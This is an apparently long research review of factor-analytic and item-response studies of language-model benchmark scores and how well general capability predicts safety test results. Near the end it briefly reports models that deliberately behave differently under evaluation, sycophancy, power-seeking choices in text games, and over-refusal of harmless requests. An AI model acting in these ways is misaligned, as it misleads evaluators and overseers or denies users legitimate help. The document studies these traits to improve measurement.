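P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*₁ × mathematics + *a*₂ × social − *b*))

The weights are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a higher *b* makes the question harder. In a teaching module on these models, Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003) note that the curve relating ability to success becomes a surface when there is more than one ability.

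Suppose a question depends only on social ability, with a weight of 2 and *b* = 1. Model A has a 33% chance of answering correctly, and Model B has a 67% chance. If the question instead has a weight of 1 on each ability and the same *b*, both models have a 50% chance, because each model's strength in one ability makes up for its weakness in the other.

IRT usually assumes that, among models with the same abilities, getting one question right does not make getting another right more likely. Questions about the same passage can violate this assumption. HiToM's questions may well do so, because a model that misreads one event in a story could get several questions about that story wrong.

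#### A factor need not be a single ability

Even a factor that fits well may not correspond to one ability. In the 1910s, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when each test uses a random selection from many small, independent abilities. Shalizi simulated this with 50 test-takers, 11 tests and 500 abilities. A single factor accounted for 42% of the variance and passed a statistical test of fit.

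A factor could also arise from similarities in how tests are scored. Huan and colleagues' SFT models did badly on several unrelated tests, probably because they wrote out long reasoning before every answer. If the score matrix included many such models, those tests could form a factor that reflected answer format more than ability.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, is a more careful way to choose the number of factors. It compares the real eigenvalues with those of random data, because even random scores produce some eigenvalues above 1.

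1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real scores.
2. Create many random data sets with the same numbers of models and tests. One way is to shuffle each column separately, which keeps the scores but removes the links between tests.
3. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than, for example, 95% of the largest eigenvalues from the random data.
4. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second-largest random ones, and continue until one falls short.

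The method has performed well in many simulations, but it can miss strongly correlated abilities. In the example, the second eigenvalue is 0.6, while the second random eigenvalue is usually close to 1, since the four random eigenvalues also add up to 4. Adding more models would not help, because all four random eigenvalues would then approach 1.

Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, explain this problem, known as shadowing. Shuffling the columns makes variation from a strong first factor part of the noise, which raises the threshold for later factors. They give students' overall ability in educational tests as an example of such a factor. Their solution, deflation, is to estimate the first factor, subtract it from the data and look for further factors in what remains.

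Another solution is revised parallel analysis, which tests for a second factor using simulated data that already contain one factor. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) compares it with the original method. In the example, the simulated data would have a second eigenvalue of about 0.33, so with enough models the real value of 0.6 would indicate a second factor. But some researchers combine this method with the Kaiser criterion, which would reject the second factor again because 0.6 is below 1.

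More tests would also make the second ability easier to find. With ten mathematics tests and ten social tests, and the same correlations as before, the second eigenvalue would be 2.2. Parallel analysis would usually detect the second ability using scores from a few hundred models, although the two abilities would be no more distinct than with four tests.

A similar problem occurs in real data from a personality questionnaire. *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* reports a fifth eigenvalue of 1.09, below the threshold of 1.33 expected from random data, so parallel analysis kept four factors. Yet a confirmatory model with the five expected factors fit acceptably on one common measure.

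Small samples make the number of factors harder to determine. Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido (2019), in *Searching for G*, note that parallel analysis has difficulty with fewer than 500 test-takers. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, factor-analyzed 27 tasks using scores from only 29 language models.

### How the choice of models affects the factors

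Correlations between test scores depend on which models are included as well as on what the tests measure. Suppose researchers combine equal numbers of old and new models. Within each generation, the tests correlate as they do in the example, but the new models score two standard deviations higher on every test.

| | One generation | Both generations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same subject | 0.80 | 0.90 |
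| Correlation, different subjects | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Share of first component | 75% | 87.5% |
| Correlation between abilities | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation of the gap, in original units | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Combining generations of models makes the general factor look much stronger, but it doesn't change the gaps between models' mathematical and social abilities. Those gaps seem less important only because the models in the combined data differ more in overall level. Even if the two abilities were unrelated within each generation, tests of one would correlate at 0.5 with tests of the other in the combined data.

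Differences in model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Shalizi also notes that two distinct groups of test-takers can produce the same correlations as one continuous factor, so a general factor might partly reflect a divide between old and new models.

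#### Near-copies

Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of one another. Treating them as independent makes the findings seem more precise than they are and gives large model families too much influence, a problem Hardy and colleagues call "pseudo-replication". In Burnell and colleagues' study, 21 of the 29 models came from three developers, and nine of the 21 were versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

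Near-copies of a model can raise or lower the correlations. Suppose 40 independent models have mathematical and social abilities that correlate at 0.75. Adding ten copies of a model that is 0.7 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.7 below in social ability lowers the correlation to about 0.59. Adding ten copies of a model that is two standard deviations above average in both raises it to about 0.86.

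Parallel analysis can also find too many factors when models are related. In simulations of data with related rows, *Estimating and accounting for unobserved covariates in high dimensional correlated data* (2018) found that parallel analysis greatly overestimated the number of factors. Parallel analysis of a benchmark matrix could therefore miss a real ability when there is a strong general factor, or count similarities within a model family as an ability.

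#### Missing scores

Few models have scores on every test, and the gaps are rarely random. The version of LiveCodeBench that Stanford AIMS Lab describes covers 72 models and 1,055 programming problems, but it has only 88.8% of the possible results because older models were tested on earlier, smaller sets of problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so less capable models tend to have more missing scores.

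Filling in missing scores can create or hide a relationship between tests. Suppose half the models in the example, chosen at random, are missing a score on S1. If researchers predict each missing score from M1, the correlation between the two tests rises from 0.60 to about 0.73, because the predicted scores are perfectly correlated with M1. If they instead use the average S1 score for every missing one, the correlation falls to about 0.42. Burnell and colleagues limited the problem by excluding several tasks with many missing scores and using only models that were missing scores on fewer than three of the remaining tasks.

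#### Abilities without enough tests

Factor analysis can find an ability only if at least two columns test it. If we remove S2 from the example, a single factor, mathematical ability, fits the remaining three tests perfectly. It explains 45% of the variance in S1, and the other 55% appears to be unique to that test. Only 20 of those 55 percentage points are actually unique. The other 35 come from social ability, which the analysis cannot separate from luck or badly worded questions.

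Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory of benchmarks has groups for subjects such as programming, tool use and safety, but none for theory of mind, stories or literature. One of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks, NarrativeQA, consists of questions about books and film scripts, but none of the tasks was designed to test theory of mind. Their analysis therefore could not have found a separate theory of mind factor, however much the models differed in that ability.

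## What factor analyses of public benchmark scores have found

Most factor analyses of public benchmark scores find a strong general factor, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Studies have reported between one and eight factors, and much of this variation comes from their choice of models, tests and statistical rules. None included enough tests of theory of mind or literature to show whether these depend on separate abilities.

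### How much one factor explains

Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They found a general factor and a narrower one that covered knowledge, reading and writing.

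Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even simpler structure with only one factor. They used parallel analysis on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it.

A factor this strong can make a second one hard to detect, as in the earlier example with four tests. Here the general factor would account for about 7.75 of the eigenvalues' total of ten, leaving about 2.25. With 156 models, ordinary parallel analysis keeps a second component only if its eigenvalue is above roughly 1.3, more than half of that remainder. If Haznitrama and colleagues used ordinary parallel analysis, they could easily have missed a smaller factor.

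The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, relies on the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that scores predicted from the index closely match models' actual scores. In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and range from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component is close to a simple average.

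Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The methods note reverses these two figures, but the gap is small either way.) Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One set of scores in the collection covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer of those two higher.

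### What is left after the general factor

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis separates agentic work from vision and advanced mathematics. Its weights are positive for tests in which a model does office tasks, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio, and negative for two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, hence the term "Claudiness" in the analysis's title, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

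Parallel analysis put this component on the borderline between a real pattern and noise. The component may also reflect differences between developers more than differences in abilities, since successive models from one developer share much of their training. The study filled in each model's missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make models from the same developer look more alike than they are.

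The component does not separate reasoning models from others. Its lowest scorers include the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini, along with three versions of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Epoch AI also merged each model's reasoning settings and kept the highest score on each benchmark, so the analysis cannot show how turning on thinking mode affects a model's profile.

Outside researchers have extended the index to four axes, using multidimensional item response theory. They treated each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single scale cannot represent both humans and models, because people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but most score near chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

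The four axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. They depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The final version adds the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

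*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found the most detailed structure, extracting eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The researchers named the factors with the help of language models, and the names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgement. Two models with nearly identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had clearly different profiles on these factors.

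Some of the eight factors are weakly supported. No task has a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgement, and the task with the highest loading is a test of recognising toxic comments. The factors also tend to group tasks by answer format. Classification tasks dominate three factors, and tasks that require written answers dominate another three. DeepSeek-R1 graded the written answers, so a factor could partly reflect which answers that model scores highly.

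### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | Principal components | One large component and a borderline second |
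| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Exploratory factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Confirmatory factor analysis | A general factor and six specific ones |

The number of factors an analysis finds depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues kept eight by combining the Kaiser criterion, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a requirement to explain 85% of the variance. With 60 models and 44 tasks, even random scores would usually have a largest eigenvalue above 3, so the Kaiser criterion would keep many meaningless factors.

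The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, so a few unusual models did not create them. But most of the data stayed the same, so accidental patterns could have survived too. In a harder test, they used factors from 48 older models to describe 12 newer ones, and the average error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that newer models have moved within the same structure, but the larger error could also mean that the structure fits newer models less well.

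Rotation can hide a general factor that is present in the data. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that favours factors that each affect only a few tasks, so it divides the influence of a general factor among several narrower ones. If one study reports eight factors and another reports one, the models do not necessarily differ.

The choice of tests also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten widely used benchmarks, while Maimon's team included tasks as different as grammar, summarisation and medical questions. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include at least two tests of the same narrow ability.

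In other studies, the researchers choose the number of factors before the analysis. Hardy and colleagues had six specific factors because they assigned one to each of their six benchmarks. Their result supports that arrangement over some alternatives, but it does not show that language models have exactly six abilities besides a general one.

### Six rival structures for 4,000 models

Hardy and colleagues worked with answers to individual questions instead of total scores. Their data came from models that people had submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by 13 March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks are:

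- IFEval, which tests instruction following
- MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions
- MMLU-Pro, which covers academic knowledge
- BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
- MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories.

The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so the researchers drew a small random set from each benchmark and fitted six possible structures to the answers. They repeated this 400 times.

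In the table below, misfit (RMSEA) measures the gap between the correlations a structure implies and the observed ones, so lower is better. Prediction (AUC) measures how well the structure predicts answers held back from the analysis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
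| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor structure because it did well on both fit and prediction. The correlated version fitted better but predicted much worse, which they attribute to its flexibility.

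The evidence against correlated abilities is weaker than the table suggests, because overfitting does not convincingly explain all of these results. The structure with six correlated abilities is the same as the one with six unrelated abilities, except that it also estimates 15 correlations. That is a small addition when each analysis used around 3,000 models, yet the prediction score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. A problem with how the software estimated or scored the correlated structures seems at least as likely as overfitting.

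The advantage of the bifactor structure over a single factor is also partly due to flexibility. On another measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit, the single factor scored 0.760 and the bifactor structure 0.843. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, the bifactor structure still scored 0.797, so almost half of its advantage remained even though the benchmark labels were meaningless. None of the six structures reached 0.95, the usual standard for a good fit.

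The general factor was closely related to model size. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about one unit higher on it, and this estimate barely changed with the choice of questions. This fits Kearns's argument that abilities extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for size. The specific factors, except the one for MMLU-Pro, had little relationship with size.

A general factor score can also rank the best models differently from the leaderboard's average score. After Hardy and colleagues adjusted for differences such as who submitted each model, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%.

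### Better instruction following, worse story reasoning?

MuSR (Multistep Soft Reasoning), introduced by Zayne Sprague and colleagues in 2024, is the closest to a test of story comprehension on this leaderboard, though it does not cover style, voice or theme. A model reads a story of up to about a thousand words and has to solve a murder, assign people to suitable jobs, or work out where a character will look for an object. The questions about objects test whether the model can track a character's false beliefs, much like the earlier question about Maya's keys.

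Hardy and colleagues estimated how the general factor and the specific factors for IFEval and MuSR varied with each model's labels. A positive number means that models with a given label had a higher level of the factor, after controlling for size, contributor and the other labels.

| Label | General factor | IFEval factor | MuSR factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chat template | −0.22 | +1.82 | −1.03 |
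| Chat model (preference training and similar methods) | −1.05 | −0.84 | +0.52 |
| Fine-tuned for a particular domain | −1.16 | −0.80 | +0.39 |
| Merged from other models | −0.65 | −0.79 | +0.41 |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 | −0.86 | +0.70 |
| Continued pretraining | −1.51 | −1.05 | +0.72 |

They suggest that techniques for improving instruction following may impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. The structures they tested overestimated the relationship between IFEval and MuSR more than that between any other pair of benchmarks, a further sign that the two diverge.

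However, only the chat-template label combines better instruction following with worse results on MuSR. The label for chat models, which covers preference training, has the opposite pattern. The paper's text also describes a small decline on the MuSR factor as models get larger, but its table of estimates shows a slight rise of 0.04. That estimate is too unstable to mean much.

A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. On this leaderboard, the label records whether the test used those markers, so it describes the test conditions as well as the model. The leaderboard provides no solved examples with GPQA and MuSR questions, the two benchmarks whose factors were clearly lower with the template (−0.66 for GPQA). It provides several with BBH and MMLU-Pro questions, and their factors hardly changed (−0.03 and +0.08). The chat markers may therefore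 interfere with multiple-choice answers mainly when a model has no examples to copy, which would be a problem of format rather than a loss of ability.

The MuSR factor is also hard to measure. Its reliability was 0.29, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.85 for the general factor. One reason is that most models on the leaderboard did poorly on MuSR, answering 42.8% of its questions correctly on average, when guessing would give about 35%.

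A specific factor leaves out whatever the general factor predicts, so a group of models can have a positive number in the last column without having done well on MuSR. Models with pretraining alone, for example, were 0.70 higher on the MuSR factor but 1.19 lower on the general factor, so their actual MuSR scores could easily have been lower.

Even with better measurement, these would still be associations, because nobody assigned the training methods at random. People who submit chat models may start from different base models, use different data and test more versions before choosing one. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for size and contributor, but they warn that the labels are of unknown quality and that readers should not interpret the estimates causally.

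The results are even less informative about RLVR. The Tülu 3 models, which were trained with RLVR, came out in November 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 and its distilled models in January 2025. The data could therefore include both RLVR models and distilled models, but the leaderboard has no label for reasoning training. An RLVR model would probably have the same label as a chat model trained on human preferences, and a distilled model would have learned its reasoning through SFT.

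### Tests of stories and beliefs are mostly missing

None of these studies lists a dedicated theory of mind benchmark, such as HiToM or ToMBench, or a test of literary interpretation. MuSR's questions about beliefs come closest to testing theory of mind, but Hardy and colleagues grouped them with the murder mysteries and job assignments in a single factor, so an ability to track beliefs could not appear separately.

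Maimon and colleagues included two tests based largely on stories. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long texts, and SQuALITY requires summaries of short stories. Both belong mainly to a factor that the researchers call precision and fidelity, with loadings of 0.41 for QuALITY and 0.78 for SQuALITY. The MATH benchmark also loads on this factor, at 0.49. The researchers attribute this to the fact that small errors are penalised both in summarising a story and in solving a mathematics problem. If so, the factor may depend more on accuracy than on understanding plot or character.

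Epoch AI's collection includes Fiction.liveBench, the test of long stories described earlier, but this benchmark is not among those with the largest weights on either component. Its scores cover only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores are likely to correlate less when the models come from such a short period, so a lower correlation between Fiction.liveBench and other tests would not necessarily show that stories require a separate ability.

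The benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues cite cover science, programming, instruction following, long documents and tool use. Their single factor shows that models good at one of these tend to be good at the rest. Because the benchmarks don't test literary interpretation, the factor can't show whether the same models are good at tasks such as explaining an unreliable narrator.

### One deep ability, or everything improving at once?

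Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

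Training an AI system on a single task can produce either narrow or broad abilities. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two readings predict similar correlations between benchmark scores, so more factor analysis of this kind is unlikely to settle the question. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the Claude models in the data were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' large spending on specialised training data also supports that reading, but they might buy such data even if training on it had broad benefits.

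A third possibility, between these two, is that making a model larger and training it on more text improves many separate abilities at once, without developers having to work on each. The general factor would then reflect scale. Hardy and colleagues found a close relationship between the general factor and model size, which fits this explanation but also fits the deep reading if larger models have more of one ability.

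Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training, then checking whether the results correlate with general capability. A strong correlation would support the deep reading. However, developers rarely disclose their training data, so it is difficult to know which tasks count as unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make weak correlations seem more common than they are.

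Haznitrama and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They gave ten models three tasks adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one part, a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is compatible with either reading.

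Training experiments can provide more direct evidence. If there is one deep ability, improving a model at mathematics should also make it better at unrelated tasks. In the experiments described earlier, RLVR on mathematics usually changed scores on other language tasks very little, which fits the contingent reading better. This evidence applies only to the RLVR stage, and pretraining could still build a broad ability that RLVR then develops in particular directions.

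The difference between the deep and contingent readings matters most for abilities that bring in little revenue, such as literary interpretation. If the deep reading is right, literary interpretation should improve as models get better at programming and science. If the contingent reading is right, it may improve only when developers work on it, and the Epoch Capabilities Index could keep rising even if literary interpretation does not improve.

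## Whether general capability scores predict safety-relevant behaviour

General capability scores predict a model's results on some safety tests but not on others. They are most predictive on tests of knowledge or understanding, such as recognising an ethical problem in an everyday situation. They poorly predict a model's tendencies, such as whether it helps with a harmful request or guesses when it does not know an answer. Some unsafe behaviour may come from a failure to understand what people want, but there is little direct evidence of this.

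### Which safety tests rise with capability

A new model may do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this is. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. A model's capability score was its value on the first principal component of these tests, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results of each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer.

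| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | +0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resists prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
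| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Several safety tests therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test did.

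The tests at the top of the table mostly measure whether a model can tell what is true, what is right or what a text means. Those lower down mostly measure how a model behaves when a user pressures it or a game rewards bad behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and tendencies, but they warn against relying on it without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments about which tests would correlate with capability often turned out to be wrong.

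QuALITY is in the table because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. It is also one of the two story-based tests in Maimon and colleagues' factor analysis. Its correlation of 0.89 suggests that these models' understanding of long texts improved along with their other abilities. But the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and a range that wide makes most abilities look closely related.

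The jailbreak results are less certain. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.1. WMDP's negative correlation is expected, because its safety score falls when a model answers more questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity correctly.

#### The same trait, scored in two ways

Whether a trait seems to follow capability can also depend on how researchers score it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, it correlated with accuracy at 0.955, but a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.201.

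The difference arises because the Brier score adds two things together:

Brier score = calibration error + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This form applies to a model that always states the same confidence, and it squares the calibration error. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but says it is 80% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and says it is 60% sure.

| | Calibration error | Second term | Brier score |
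|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, 80% sure | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60% accurate, 60% sure | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but gets a much worse Brier score because it is less accurate. A developer could therefore improve a model's score substantially by raising its accuracy, without improving its calibration.

### Two dimensions in 16 benchmarks

Ren and colleagues decided in advance which tests measured capability and which measured safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, instead derived the grouping from the models' answers. The researchers applied multidimensional item response theory to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, without labels showing which questions were which. They found two main dimensions, which they identified as general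 reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

The table gives the correlation between models' scores on some of the benchmarks and their positions on each dimension.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
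| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| JailbreakTrigger (resisting jailbreaks) | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Scores on tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks depended mainly on the safety dimension, but scores on BBQ, also a safety test, depended mainly on reasoning. One BBQ question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To avoid an ageist answer, a model has to keep track of who is who and use only the evidence in the text, much as in reading comprehension. A low score could therefore reflect poor reasoning as well as bias.

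Ren and colleagues' results help explain this. They separated BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer from those that supply it. Capability correlated negatively with scores on the first kind (−0.37) and positively with scores on the second (+0.77). Ai2's correlation of 0.85 suggests that the second kind dominated the combined score, or that scores on both kinds rose with capability in its newer set of models.

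#### Does mathematics make models less safe?

Models that did well on MATH probably tended to be slightly safer, even though MATH's correlation with the safety dimension is −0.41. The direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary, and HarmBench and the jailbreak tests also have negative correlations, so the safer models seem to be at the negative end. The signs would also be negative if the safer models were at the positive end and the jailbreak scores counted successful attacks. That explanation fits less well because ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which the models averaged a near-perfect 92%, has a negative correlation too.

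In either case, the figure compares different models, not one model before and after training. MATH and IFEval are the only reasoning benchmarks with a statistically significant correlation with the safety dimension. Scores on both depend heavily on post-training, which can teach a model to put an answer in a box or follow an instruction exactly. Developers who invest more in post-training may also do more to teach their models to refuse harmful requests. This would produce a correlation between MATH scores and safety even if mathematical ability had no effect on safety.

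The before-and-after experiments described earlier give better evidence, but their results are mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' study, training on mathematics lowered accuracy on a test of when to refuse requests, but in *CFA* it left refusals of harmful prompts unchanged.

Ai2's data also include no models released after March 2025, so they cover only the first few months of widely available open reasoning models. The two dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks. Most of the ten safety tests concern harmful requests, so a dimension that reflects refusing them was likely to appear.

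### How one average can cancel opposite tendencies

Safety is more than one trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

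- **Refusal strictness:** three tests of refusing harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. OR-Bench-Hard checks whether a model answers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that a model should decline.
- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench, which contains harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which concerns health.

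Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models very similarly (0.89). Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

An average of these tests can hide the difference between a strict model and a permissive one, as three invented models show.

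| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Permissive | 45% | 85% | 65% |
| Discerning | 95% | 85% | 90% |

The discerning model correctly has the highest average. But the strict model, which would frustrate many ordinary users, has the same average as the permissive model, which would help with more than half of harmful requests. Adding a second test of harmful requests, with the same results as the first, would raise the strict model's average to 75% and lower the permissive model's to 58%, making the strict model seem much safer even though neither model had changed.

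The published correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard average −0.18, so the three scores do not rise and fall together and partly cancel out when averaged. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the average correlation to 0.78. The combined score then consistently measures strictness, but a stricter model is not always better. Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable in exchange for preventing a harmful answer.

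The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker than the evidence for more than one. Different versions of parallel analysis kept two or three factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider "at least two" the robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks scored by searching responses for set phrases, so the contextual-harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data these methods are normally used on.

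The study included no general capability tests, so it does not show which factors correlate with capability. Truthfulness may well do so, since TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.81 with capability in Ren and colleagues' study, although the two teams scored the test differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that their statistical model could help detect some models that deliberately behaved differently under evaluation.

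#### A single benchmark can mix traits too

Even HarmBench, a single benchmark, measures more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 models in HELM Safety, which combines HarmBench and four other benchmarks into one score. HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful help, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate ability for each kind of request predicted held-out answers better than the best model with a single ability (log-loss 0.258 versus 0.322; lower is better).

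Ai2 similarly found that HarmBench's copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, were much less related to the safety dimension than its requests for phishing emails were. An AI system could raise its HarmBench score by refusing to quote songs while still helping with fraud just as often.

Stewart and colleagues also found that three of the four HELM Safety datasets on refusing harmful requests barely separated the models, because their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%. Averaging all four makes the models look more alike than they do on HarmBench, which still separates them.

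### How often leading models guess

A model that does not know a fact can admit it or give a wrong answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The table lists this rate beside each model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). Gemini 4 Argon's index score comes from the index's launch in October (Artificial Analysis,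 2026).

| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | about 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | 4% |

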